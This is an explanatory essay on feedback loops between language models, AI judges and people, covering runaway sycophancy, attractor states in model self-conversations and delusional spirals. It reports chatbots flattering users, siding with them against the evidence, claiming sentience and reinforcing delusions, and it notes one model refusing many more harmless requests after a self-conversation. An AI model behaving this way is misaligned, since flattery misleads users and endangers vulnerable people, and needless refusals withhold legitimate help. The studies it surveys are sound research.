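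Small changes in a test can alter these figures. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which sycophancy changed substantially when users phrased a claim as a question. It also warns that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against human judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their judge, which agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

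The flat trend since 2024 is evidence against a strong runaway effect, but users may still rate agreement more highly. Developers now train against sycophancy, which may be offsetting the effect of those ratings.

### One-way selection or a runaway?

The geneticist Ronald Fisher described how selection can reinforce itself. If some peahens prefer males with long tails, those males father more chicks. The chicks tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers. Because the two kinds of gene tend to occur together, selection for long tails also spreads the preference. As the preference spreads, long-tailed males gain a bigger advantage.

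This process, called runaway selection, can make tails longer and the preference for them stronger until the harm to males' survival outweighs the gain in mates.

In the earlier example of preference training, the model became more agreeable but the raters' preference for agreement stayed the same. For a runaway loop, that preference would have to grow too. Suppose that every 10-point rise in agreement makes raters like agreement more, adding 0.5 to the weight of agreeing answers.

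| Round | Agreement if ratings stay the same | Agreement if the preference grows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 69% | 85% |
| 4 | 77% | 96% |

The first round is identical in both cases, so researchers can't use an episode such as the GPT-4o update to tell them apart. They would need to track both the ratings and the model's behaviour over several rounds.

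Sycophancy could increase in a runaway loop if human raters get used to an agreeable chatbot, come to expect agreement, and mark down a model that corrects them. But raters might instead tire of flattery, and their ratings would then provide negative feedback. We can't tell which happens from the three collections of preferences, because they come from different groups of people and don't show how the same person's taste changed with exposure.

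AI raters could be a closer parallel to Fisher's birds. A language model can use the same weights to write answers and to judge them, much as a bird can carry genes for both a long tail and a preference for long tails. If training made a model more agreeable, it might also make the model rate agreement more highly. Using that model to judge its successor's answers could then strengthen both tendencies. Some models favour their own writing, but that alone doesn't show that they rate agreement more highly from one version to the next.

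Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested part of this process by having an AI judge reward a small Llama model according to values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another AI model wrote the judge's instructions, and some of them rewarded agreement. For social harmony, for example, the judge was instructed to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

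For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one model with instructions that emphasised the value and another with instructions that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases and the second in 36.9%. The gap grew from 1.1 percentage points at step 250 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

This shows that an AI judge can amplify sycophancy. But the judge's instructions stayed fixed, so the experiment showed one-way selection rather than a runaway feedback loop. The researchers had also chosen values that seemed likely to produce the effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

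A direct test for a runaway would train two chains of models from the same starting point. The original model would judge every generation in one chain, while in the other each new model would judge the next. If agreement rose faster in the second chain, and the newer judges also gave agreement higher scores on a fixed set of answers, that would be evidence of a runaway. Until such evidence exists, one-way selection better describes how users' approval affects a model.

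## Where does a model end up when it keeps reading its own words?

When two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, the software passes each copy's message to the other as if a user had typed it. The weights stay fixed, so only the text changes. But each new message depends on the earlier ones, and after 30 exchanges the opening "Hello!" is a tiny part of what each copy reads, and the model wrote almost all the rest.

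Experiments on songbirds show that repeated copying can improve what is copied, so a model's text won't necessarily get steadily worse as the model keeps reading its own words, the way a photocopy of a photocopy does.

### Birdsong that recovers

Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating adult males. A male that grows up without hearing one develops an abnormal song, with overlong notes, stuttered syllables and an irregular rhythm. For *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (2009), Fehér, Wang and colleagues kept each of 13 young birds in a soundproof chamber with one of these males as its tutor, then used some of the pupils as tutors for the next generation.

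The pupils typically copied all of their tutor's syllables and didn't invent new ones, but they changed some of them. They kept syllables shorter than 230 milliseconds at almost exactly the original length and shortened the longer ones. One pupil cut a syllable from an average of 367 milliseconds to 243. If a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, pupils reduced it to between 20% and 30% of their own song.

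These changes accumulated, and within three or four generations the songs were close to normal. On one combined measure of sound, isolated males averaged 1.3, their pupils 0.3, later generations 0.03 and normal birds −0.4. Songs also moved towards normal in a small colony descended from one isolated male and three females.

On the same measure, tutors whose songs differed by one unit had pupils whose songs differed by about 0.86. Because this gain is below 1, unusual songs move back towards a typical value, an effect Fehér and colleagues compare to a spring. At a gain of exactly 1, copying errors would make the song drift randomly without limit. None of the pupils had a normal song to copy, so the correction came from the birds' own learning tendencies, which are probably genetic and acted again at every copy.

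A later experiment is closer to a model reading its own words. In *Statistical learning in songbirds*, Fehér, Ljubičić and colleagues (2017) raised 12 pairs of brothers without any adult song. One brother in each pair could peck a key to hear a recording of his own recent singing, which software updated every 20 minutes. These birds developed distinct syllable types about as fast as birds trained on adult song. Their untrained brothers started about ten days later and never reached the same level. In other respects, though, the self-trained birds sounded slightly more like their brothers than like normal birds.

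The recordings contained only what the bird himself had sung. His untrained brothers could hear themselves too, but a brain area needed for song learning stops responding to song while a bird is singing. The delayed playback got around this. Unlike a chatbot in conversation, the finch was learning, so the loop changed his brain as well as his next song.

### Where a chain of learners settles

Language researchers call this kind of chain iterated learning, because each learner learns from what an earlier one produced. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain leads if the learners reason perfectly about probabilities.

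Each learner starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible language before hearing any speech. After hearing some, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how likely that language is to produce the speech and then rescaling them to add up to 1. It picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and speaks it to the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, whatever language the first speaker used, the chance of a later learner speaking a given language approaches that language's prior probability, as long as learners can sometimes switch languages.

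Suppose there are two languages, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3. Each learner hears one word, and 10% of the time a speaker uses the other language's word by mistake. After hearing an A word, the learner's probability for A is

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.955.

After a B word, it is

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.206.

A speaker of B says an A word 10% of the time and a B word 90% of the time, so the next learner switches to A with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206, or about 0.28. The same calculation gives about 0.12 for a switch from A to B. The shares stop changing when switches to A are as common as switches to B. This happens at 70% A, because 0.7 × 0.12 and 0.3 × 0.28 are both 0.084.

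If the first speaker uses B, the chance of finding A is 28% after one learner, 45% after two and 65% after five. Each generation leaves about 60% of the gap, so the gain is 0.6. The first speaker's influence enters the chain once and fades, while the prior acts on every learner. Without mistakes, the first language would last forever.

The outcome changes if every learner picks the more likely language. The calculations below use Griffiths and Kalish's formulas with the same 0.7 prior, and include cases where half the words fit both languages.

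| How learners choose | Mistaken words | Words that fit both languages | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to probability | 10% | None | 70% |
| In proportion to probability | 10% | Half | 70% |
| Always the likelier language | 10% | None | 50% |
| Always the likelier language | 10% | Half | 92% |
| Always the likelier language | 40% | None | 100% |

The 92% would be the same if the prior for A were only 0.51. Learners who always choose the likelier language choose A whenever a word is ambiguous, however slight their preference for it. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* argues more generally that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong patterns shared by all languages.

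Copies of a language model have identical weights, so they fit the proof's assumption of a shared prior better than people do. But a chatbot usually reads the whole conversation, not just the last message, so the opening can keep some influence. Developers also often set the software to favour likelier tokens, which is closer to always picking the likelier language. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect long conversations to reflect the model more than the opening, possibly exaggerating the model's tendencies, but it can't predict what the models will talk about.

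### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such endpoints in debates on 20 controversial topics. Two models, one supporting a statement and the other opposing it, debated for 20 turns. Some debates paired two copies of the same model, and others paired different models from a set of seven.

The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Replies from different models started in roughly the same region and moved apart over the debate. When a model debated itself, the replies tended to end up in a region specific to that model. Ko and Geiping compare these regions to attractors, which are states that a repeated process keeps returning to from different starting points.

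One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence that the models end up in separate regions than they took it to be. It divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and the nearest other model's by the spread of the first model's own endpoints. All the models scored above 1, but the score can't be below 1, because the distance between two groups of points includes the spread within each. Two equally spread groups that overlapped completely would score 2, and four of the eight models in this comparison scored less than that.

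Their other evidence is stronger. When they repeated some of the debates with different random seeds, the models ended in similar places. Models also separated when neither side had a position to defend, so the roles of supporter and opponent didn't create the pattern. The models had recognisable styles too. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI judge gave Claude Haiku 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself and Qwen 3.5 0.12. Its scores for agreement ranged from 0.12 for Grok 4.1 to 0.84 for Nemotron.

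When different models debated each other, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. Some models were also influenced more than others. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way.

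These figures probably overstate the influence somewhat. If a model's debate with itself ended, by chance, unusually far from another model's region, a fresh debate would tend to end closer even if the other model had no effect. Models also moved sideways, in directions unrelated to their partner's usual endpoint, by about 80% of the distance between the two endpoints. A conversation between two models can therefore end somewhere that neither reaches alone.

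### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known example of an attractor in AI conversations comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 report on the model's abilities and behaviour. When two copies of the model talked freely, they usually drifted from philosophy to profuse gratitude, and then to spiritual language, symbols and near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, and according to Ko and Geiping, it appeared in more than 90% of the conversations. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) add that the word "consciousness" came up in every conversation and that Anthropic hadn't intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

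The writer Scott Alexander suggested that small biases compound, because each copy of the model responds to the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. If every message were 5% more effusive than the one before, 60 messages would increase the effusiveness nearly 19-fold, even though nobody would notice the change from one message to the next. In this explanation, the conversation has positive feedback with a gain slightly above 1.

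Compounding warmth could explain the growth, but not why the conversations turn spiritual or why they eventually settle. It may also be unnecessary, since a model could turn to spiritual language because it has learned to expect that from a long, unrestricted conversation between two AI systems. Researchers could test this by rewriting each message in a neutral tone before the other copy reads it. If the copies still became spiritual at the same rate, compounding warmth couldn't be the main cause.

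Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen reported in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (November 2026) that the pattern occurs in some models besides Claude Opus 4, but not in all. They had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages, starting from "Hello!", and used an AI judge to sort the conversations into six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss.

Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached those phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach them. The two Claude models behaved differently, so the developer alone can't explain the pattern.

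Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from the dynamics of dialogue itself, because models approached it from different starting points. But three models had the same kind of dialogue and mostly ended up elsewhere, so the model must matter too. The instructions may also have contributed, since they told the models to explore anything that "calls to you" and to engage "authentically", which is a little like the language of a meditation retreat.

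Instructions had a large effect in the experiments by Berg and colleagues. They told models to focus on their own focus and to keep feeding output back into input, then asked what, if anything, was the direct subjective experience. In this condition, seven models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In another condition, they told the models to write a history of the Roman Empire while continuously building on their earlier output. After that task, six of the seven never described an experience, so for those six, building on their own words wasn't enough to produce such descriptions. The results don't establish that any of the models had experiences.

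A long self-conversation can also affect a model's later answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues placed finished conversations before harmful requests, and all five models that had room to improve responded safely more often. The gain was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek but marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. Grok also refused about six times as many harmless requests as before. Spiritual content may not explain the gain, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer.

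### Cycles, chaos and levelling off

Loops don't always settle on a single output. Ko and Geiping cite 2025 research by Wang and colleagues in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own paraphrase until the text eventually alternated between two versions. They also cite a 2026 study by Tacheny, which found that the instructions strongly affected whether such a loop settled down or kept producing something new.

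Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found both repetition and chaos in a more unusual loop. At each step, Jones averaged the lists of numbers that represent all possible tokens, giving likelier tokens more weight, instead of picking one token. The model read a fixed prompt followed by this average, then calculated a new average that replaced the old one, so the text did not get longer.

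Jones varied the temperature, which controls how strongly likely tokens dominate the average, and the strength of a push inside the network towards philosophical topics. In one detailed scan of a small Qwen model, about 30% of the combinations of these settings met a test for chaos, in which tiny differences grow until two nearly identical runs become quite different. Most of the others produced repeating text, sometimes just "is it" over and over.

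The gain explains why both can happen in the same model. For a small change in the average, Jones shows that one trip round the loop multiplies it by

(1/*T*) × Σ × *J*.

*T* is the temperature, and Σ measures how much the competing tokens differ from one another, weighted by their probabilities. *J* measures how strongly the network's internal state responds to its input. Σ and *J* are matrices, so the gain depends on the direction of the change. When one token has almost all the probability, Σ is close to zero, so small differences disappear and the text can repeat. When several tokens compete, a slight change in the input can shift the next average considerably. The loop can therefore amplify small differences, but they can't grow forever because the result is always an average of existing tokens.

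In chaotic runs, even the computer's rounding errors can change the text. When Jones changed only how the computer grouped the runs for processing, 173 of 192 chaotic runs produced different text, compared with 7 of 192 repeating ones. Jones notes that ordinary chatbots work differently, because they choose separate tokens and their text keeps growing. But some newer reasoning methods feed averages or other continuous output back into a model.

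Other conversations level off. In the debates with no assigned positions, Ko and Geiping asked the models after every turn to rate their support for the statement from 1 to 5. Grok settled on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, but their views didn't keep growing more extreme. When different models debated each other, some opponents moved towards neutrality, some GPT models changed sides and Grok hardly moved. Small biases that compound may explain particular conversations, but this isn't a general rule for models that talk to each other.

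### Do traits spread like an infection?

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams where each agent can read what the others have done, so a habit that passes from one agent to another could spread through the group. Ko and Geiping measured how much more strongly each model showed a trait when it debated a given partner than when it debated itself. Claude Haiku caused the biggest increase in its partners' comments on the conversation, while Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 caused the biggest increases in flattery.

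These results partly resemble contagion. Contact with a particular model made a trait more common, and some models moved towards their partners much more than others, as some people catch a disease more easily. In an epidemic, people who catch the disease also pass it on, but each debate had only two models, so the results don't show whether a model that picks up flattery from one partner would pass it to the next. Researchers could test this by replacing the original partner with a new one and continuing the conversation.

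Larger groups can also grow more alike. Ko and Geiping cite simulations by Cau and colleagues in which many copies of one model moved towards agreement over several rounds of debate. This alone doesn't show that views spread between the copies, because they share the same leanings and might reach the same view separately. Ko and Geiping also cite Chuang and colleagues, who found that groups of agents had a strong built-in bias towards the scientifically accepted view.

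The comparison with an epidemic is less accurate about where a trait comes from. A virus has to arrive from outside, but a model may already flatter people without having learned it from a partner. Quarantining the most influential models might therefore limit a trait's spread but wouldn't remove every source.

The model also differs from an infected person because the influence on it comes from the text of the conversation, so deleting that text should remove the influence. A virus multiplies inside the body, so ending contact with its source usually doesn't cure the infection.

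### Revealing a tendency or creating one

When a long conversation ends somewhere surprising, the feedback loop may have revealed something already in the model or created something new. Researchers have debated the same question about human language. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes the sceptical view that repeated learning only reveals biases built into each learner. One reply is that, in simulations, the result also depends on how much language each learner hears, a factor outside the learner.

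*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* adds that a pattern found in nearly every language doesn't imply an equally strong bias in learners. In the two-language example, a prior of 0.51 for language A could give it a long-run share of 92%. Likewise, if 90% of conversations end on a spiritual theme, that doesn't show how strongly a model leans that way in a single reply.

Measuring single replies can help separate the possibilities. When Berg and colleagues asked models about subjective experience without any earlier conversation, Claude Opus 4 described having one in all 50 trials, while the other six models never did. So at least part of what appeared in Claude Opus 4's self-conversations was already a strong tendency. But the repeating patterns Jones found can't exist in a single reply, because a cycle needs several trips round the loop.

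The habits models picked up from their debate partners fall between these cases. A model may already be able to comment on a conversation, but a developer who tested it only against a copy of itself could underestimate how often it would do so with Claude Haiku.

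## Do people and chatbots amplify each other's errors?

A person carries whatever a conversation has changed into the next one, whereas if two copies of a chatbot drift into something strange while talking to each other, deleting the text undoes it. In early 2025, an accountant with no history of mental illness began using a chatbot for office work, and within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* and cite almost 300 others documented by a support organisation, the Human Line Project. They call it a delusional spiral when a long exchange with a chatbot leaves someone more and more confident of a false belief.

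An error can grow in this way only if the chatbot's replies shift towards what the person has said and the person's beliefs shift towards the replies. The loop's gain is the product of these two effects, so a weak effect in either direction can keep the gain below 1.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering bot

Chandra and colleagues studied the loop with a mathematical model of a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are safe, but the user starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

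1. The user states a view. She says "safe" or "dangerous" at random, in proportion to how strongly she believes each.
2. The bot looks up two new facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot reports one item. An impartial reply is one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, even if it is false.
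4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

An item that suggests danger would be 60% likely if vaccines were dangerous and 40% likely if they were safe. Hearing one therefore multiplies the user's odds on danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and hearing one that suggests safety divides them by 1.5. The total change depends only on how many more items suggest danger than safety. If she starts at 50%, one extra item for danger makes her 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, two make her 69% sure, four 84% and eight 96%. With twelve, the odds are 1.5¹², about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure.

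The feedback enters through step 1. Suppose she happens to say "dangerous" in the first round and a fully sycophantic bot agrees with her, without aiming to convince her of anything. She is now 60% sure, so she has a 60% chance of saying it again, which would increase her lead from one item to two, and a 40% chance of saying "safe", which would return it to zero. Her expected lead after the second round is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 items, or 1.2 times her lead after the first, so the gain is 1.2.

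Other kinds of bot respond differently to what she believes. The model's settings imply these chances that the next item will support the false claim:

| How the bot always replies | If she is 10% sure of the false claim | If she is 50% sure | If she is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartially | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| With random claims | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sycophantically, with invented facts if needed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
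| Sycophantically, with true facts only | 21% | 40% | 59% |

In the first two rows her belief makes no difference to what she hears, so there is no feedback loop.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, and counted the users who at some point became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial bot this almost never happened (the settings imply a rate below 0.8%). The rate was significantly higher even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached 50% when every reply was. At that level, the replies contained no information about vaccines, and users were as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

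At intermediate levels of sycophancy, there is a tipping point. If half the replies are sycophantic, the impartial half pulls the user towards the truth with constant strength, while the sycophantic half pulls her towards whichever claim she currently favours. The two balance when she is 60% sure of the false claim. A single item that happens to favour the false claim brings her to that point, and after a second she tends to move further from the truth. Chandra and colleagues cite tests that put the sycophancy of leading models at 50% to 70%, but only as a rough guide to this setting.

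A bot that invents facts could mislead people without any feedback, so the researchers also simulated one that made random claims regardless of what the user had said. Without the feedback loop, some users still drifted at random into false certainty, but significantly fewer than with the sycophantic bot. When every reply is a random claim, the simulation's settings imply that about 23% of users would become falsely certain, compared with 50% for sycophantic replies.

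Making the bot truthful weakened the feedback loop but did not eliminate it. With two facts to choose from, the bot can find one that favours the false claim 64% of the time. An undecided user hears the same mix of evidence as she would from an impartial bot, but once she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, most of the facts the bot chooses for her support it. With ten facts, the bot could find support for the false claim more than 99% of the time, and truthfulness would hardly protect her.

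Warning the user helped more. In another set of simulations, she knew the bot might flatter her and estimated how often it did as the conversation went on. False certainty became much rarer, and at high levels of sycophancy she noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the bot. But when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Flattery with true facts misled forewarned users more often than flattery with invented ones, probably because it is harder to detect.

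The paper's title calls users "ideal Bayesians", but the unwarned user is ideal only in her calculations, because she is wrong about the bot. For a user who correctly understands how the bot works, probability theory limits the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim to at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Most of the danger in the simulations therefore comes from misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small rate of false certainty would affect many people if a billion used such a bot.

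The model's simulated user has no friends to ask and nothing else to read, and every reply shifts her belief by the same factor. The simulations show that a spiral doesn't require faulty reasoning, but they can't show how much a reply changes a real person's belief.

### A bias passed from people to a network and back

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured how people and an AI affect each other's biases, though the AI was not a chatbot. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified new sets of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time,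 so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network. Before seeing any of its answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" averaged 56% across these trials and reached 61% in the last of six blocks. Because they gave these answers before seeing the network's, they were making the same mistake on their own by then, not simply deferring to it.

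Groups made up only of people didn't amplify the bias. After studying the first group's answers, a second group chose "more sad" 55% of the time, which is not significantly different from 53%. A third group that worked with the second group's answers barely changed. People also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. Part of this difference was due to whether the answers were labeled as an AI's or a person's. When the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, participants chose "more sad" 55% of the time in the last block instead of 61%. The rate was also 55% when the researchers told them that people's answers came from an AI.

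The network exaggerated the bias because it learned from noisy answers. People had judged only 63% of the sets of faces correctly. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, both 53% "more sad". When the labels were otherwise correct, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When they were random, it answered "more sad" every time. Random labels are unrelated to the faces, so the best strategy is to always give the more common answer. That is right 53% of the time, compared with 50.2% for mixing the two answers in the same proportions as the labels. Cleaner training data would therefore have removed most of the amplification.

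The researchers trained the network only once, on the first group, and didn't retrain it on the people it had influenced, so the experiment covers one pass from people to a network and back to other people. The bias roughly doubled on average, and nearly quadrupled if we count only the last block. It couldn't keep growing at that rate, because the share of "more sad" answers can't exceed 100%. But without the network, the first group's bias shrank with practice, from 57% "more sad" answers in the opening block to 52% in the rest. Nobody yet knows whether the learned bias would fade in the same way once people stopped using the network.

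Researchers could test whether the loop runs away by comparing two chains of retraining, much as in the proposed test for runaway sycophancy. In one chain, they would retrain the network each round on data from people who had used it, and in the other, on data from people who never had.

Another of the experiments suggests that many such loops would die out. Participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving right. An algorithm that overestimated this by about 25 percentage points shifted people's estimates by about 5 points over five blocks, a fifth of its error. A network trained on their answers would have to enlarge that shift fivefold to sustain the original error. The face network did enlarge its error roughly that much, but only because its labels were so noisy.

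The same tendency to learn from AI can also reduce errors. People who used an accurate algorithm for the dots became more accurate in the estimates they made before seeing its answer, and they improved further with practice. Participants who tried several algorithms thought the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

### Amplifying and reversing stereotypes

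AI output also affects people's social judgements. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing these pictures and in 38% afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 782 people chose character traits to fit strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, such as warm traits for women, made people's choices more stereotyped than before. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes cancelled and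 effectively reversed people's original bias.

Recommendations that went against a stereotype influenced people less than those that agreed with it. The difference was smaller with descriptions written by GPT-3.5, since people accepted unstereotypical suggestions more readily with an explanation than as a bare list of traits. Allan and colleagues prepared all the recommendations in advance, so the participants' choices never fed back into the system. The results therefore cover only how recommendations influence people, and that influence can evidently pass on corrections as well as errors.

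### What flattery does to people in a quarrel

A quarrel between friends often has no correct answer to check against, so a chatbot can take the user's side without saying anything false. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

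They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives in an eight-round chat. Half of them talked to a sycophantic model and half to one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also considered its answers better, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

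These effects could drive a loop in two ways. People who return to a flattering chatbot give it more chances to influence them, and preference training on their approval can make later models more sycophantic. But the experiment ended after one chat and asked about intentions, so it didn't show that anyone came back or became dependent. It also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them surer of themselves.

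In a related experiment with invented conflicts, people who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. A friendlier tone didn't change its influence. This partly agrees with the simulations of forewarned users, in which suspicion didn't fully protect them. However, telling people that a reply comes from an AI is a much weaker warning than telling them that it may be flattery.

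Evidence on longer use is hard to interpret. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people. Those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, and each may have increased the other.

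### Delusional spirals

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that the loop is most dangerous for people who are already vulnerable. People with psychosis, which can involve fixed false beliefs and hallucinations, tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. If the simulated user had this tendency, each reply might multiply their odds by more than 1.5. Isolation adds to the risk because fewer people are around to question the belief, and lonely people tend to use chatbots for longer.

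The researchers call this mechanism bidirectional belief amplification. To illustrate it, they simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, with varying levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user's worry that colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. An AI judge scored every message for paranoia on a scale from 1 to 10. A one-point rise in the chatbot's score predicted a 0.37-point rise in the user's next message, and a one-point rise in the user's score predicted a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's.

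These figures show influence in both directions but not a gain above 1, since their product is only 0.17. Whether paranoia grows also depends on how closely each side keeps to its own earlier level, which the analysis handled separately. The researchers had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. A language model played both the person and the chatbot, so the results can't show how a frightened person would respond.

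How a conversation develops can depend on the user. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), another study with simulated users, language associated with delusions became more common over the conversation in one group but stayed level or declined slightly in a control group. The same three language models played the chatbot for both groups.

Real conversations provide more direct evidence, though from an unusual group of people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship.

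Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no signs of delusion and had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots just as much without harm. We therefore can't conclude from the 80% figure that sycophancy caused the delusions, since the figure might be nearly as high in harmless conversations. An AI model also did the labelling, although its labels matched the researchers' almost as well as the researchers' labels matched one another's.

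*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses logs from 19 users to examine how people and chatbots influenced each other. People had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on people lasted longer. The largest effect was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later messages. Once the chatbot's messages had become delusional, they tended to stay that way for a long time. This could be because the chatbot rereads its earlier messages when it writes new ones.

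If that is right, starting a new conversation should cut the strongest connection, but the user can rebuild it. One person in Moore and colleagues' study pasted one of the chatbot's messages into several new conversations to preserve its personality. The evidence for the four effects comes from which messages tended to follow which, so a dramatic topic that both sides kept returning to could look like influence. The numbers of users and messages are also nearly the same as in Moore and colleagues' study, so the two studies probably draw on the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

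It is also unclear how common such spirals are. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is more than half a million people, but many of them would have been ill even without a chatbot. The paper also describes a published case in which a patient's delusions returned when she went back to the chatbot. She had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, so either change could explain the relapse. Hopkins and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that nobody had yet established a direct causal link between chatbots and the most serious outcomes, such as suicide.

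### Shared delusion and coevolution

Dohnány and colleagues compare the extreme form of the loop to folie à deux, in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the classic description, one person develops the delusion first, and a close companion, often cut off from others, takes it on. The loop between a person and a chatbot also involves mutual reinforcement and isolation, and contact with outsiders matters there too.

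The term "folie à deux" implies that the chatbot is a second believer, but Dohnány and colleagues say they use words such as "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand. A new chat with memory switched off starts without the delusion, while a human companion would still hold it the next morning. Augustin and colleagues also note that human conversation partners eventually get tired or irritated and stop, whereas a chatbot can keep elaborating an idea for as long as the user keeps writing.

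Another biological comparison is coevolution, in which two species each drive evolutionary change in the other. Some newts, for example, have become extremely poisonous, while the snakes that eat them have become resistant to the poison. For people and chatbots to coevolve in a comparable way, a chatbot would have to change what its users want, and the company would then have to train the next version on those new preferences. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattery when they get it, but not that it makes them want more flattery than before.

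Newt and snake populations both change over generations, but people and chatbots also change at different speeds. A chatbot's text can shift within a single reply and a person's judgement within an hour, but the model's weights change only when the company retrains it. Even then, the weights reflect the average of an enormous number of users, so one person can adapt closely to a chatbot that has hardly adapted to them, apart from notes in its memory.

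People and chatbots adapt to each other within a conversation, at least in their choice of words. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations in which GPT-4o adjusted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the chatbot's style more gradually.

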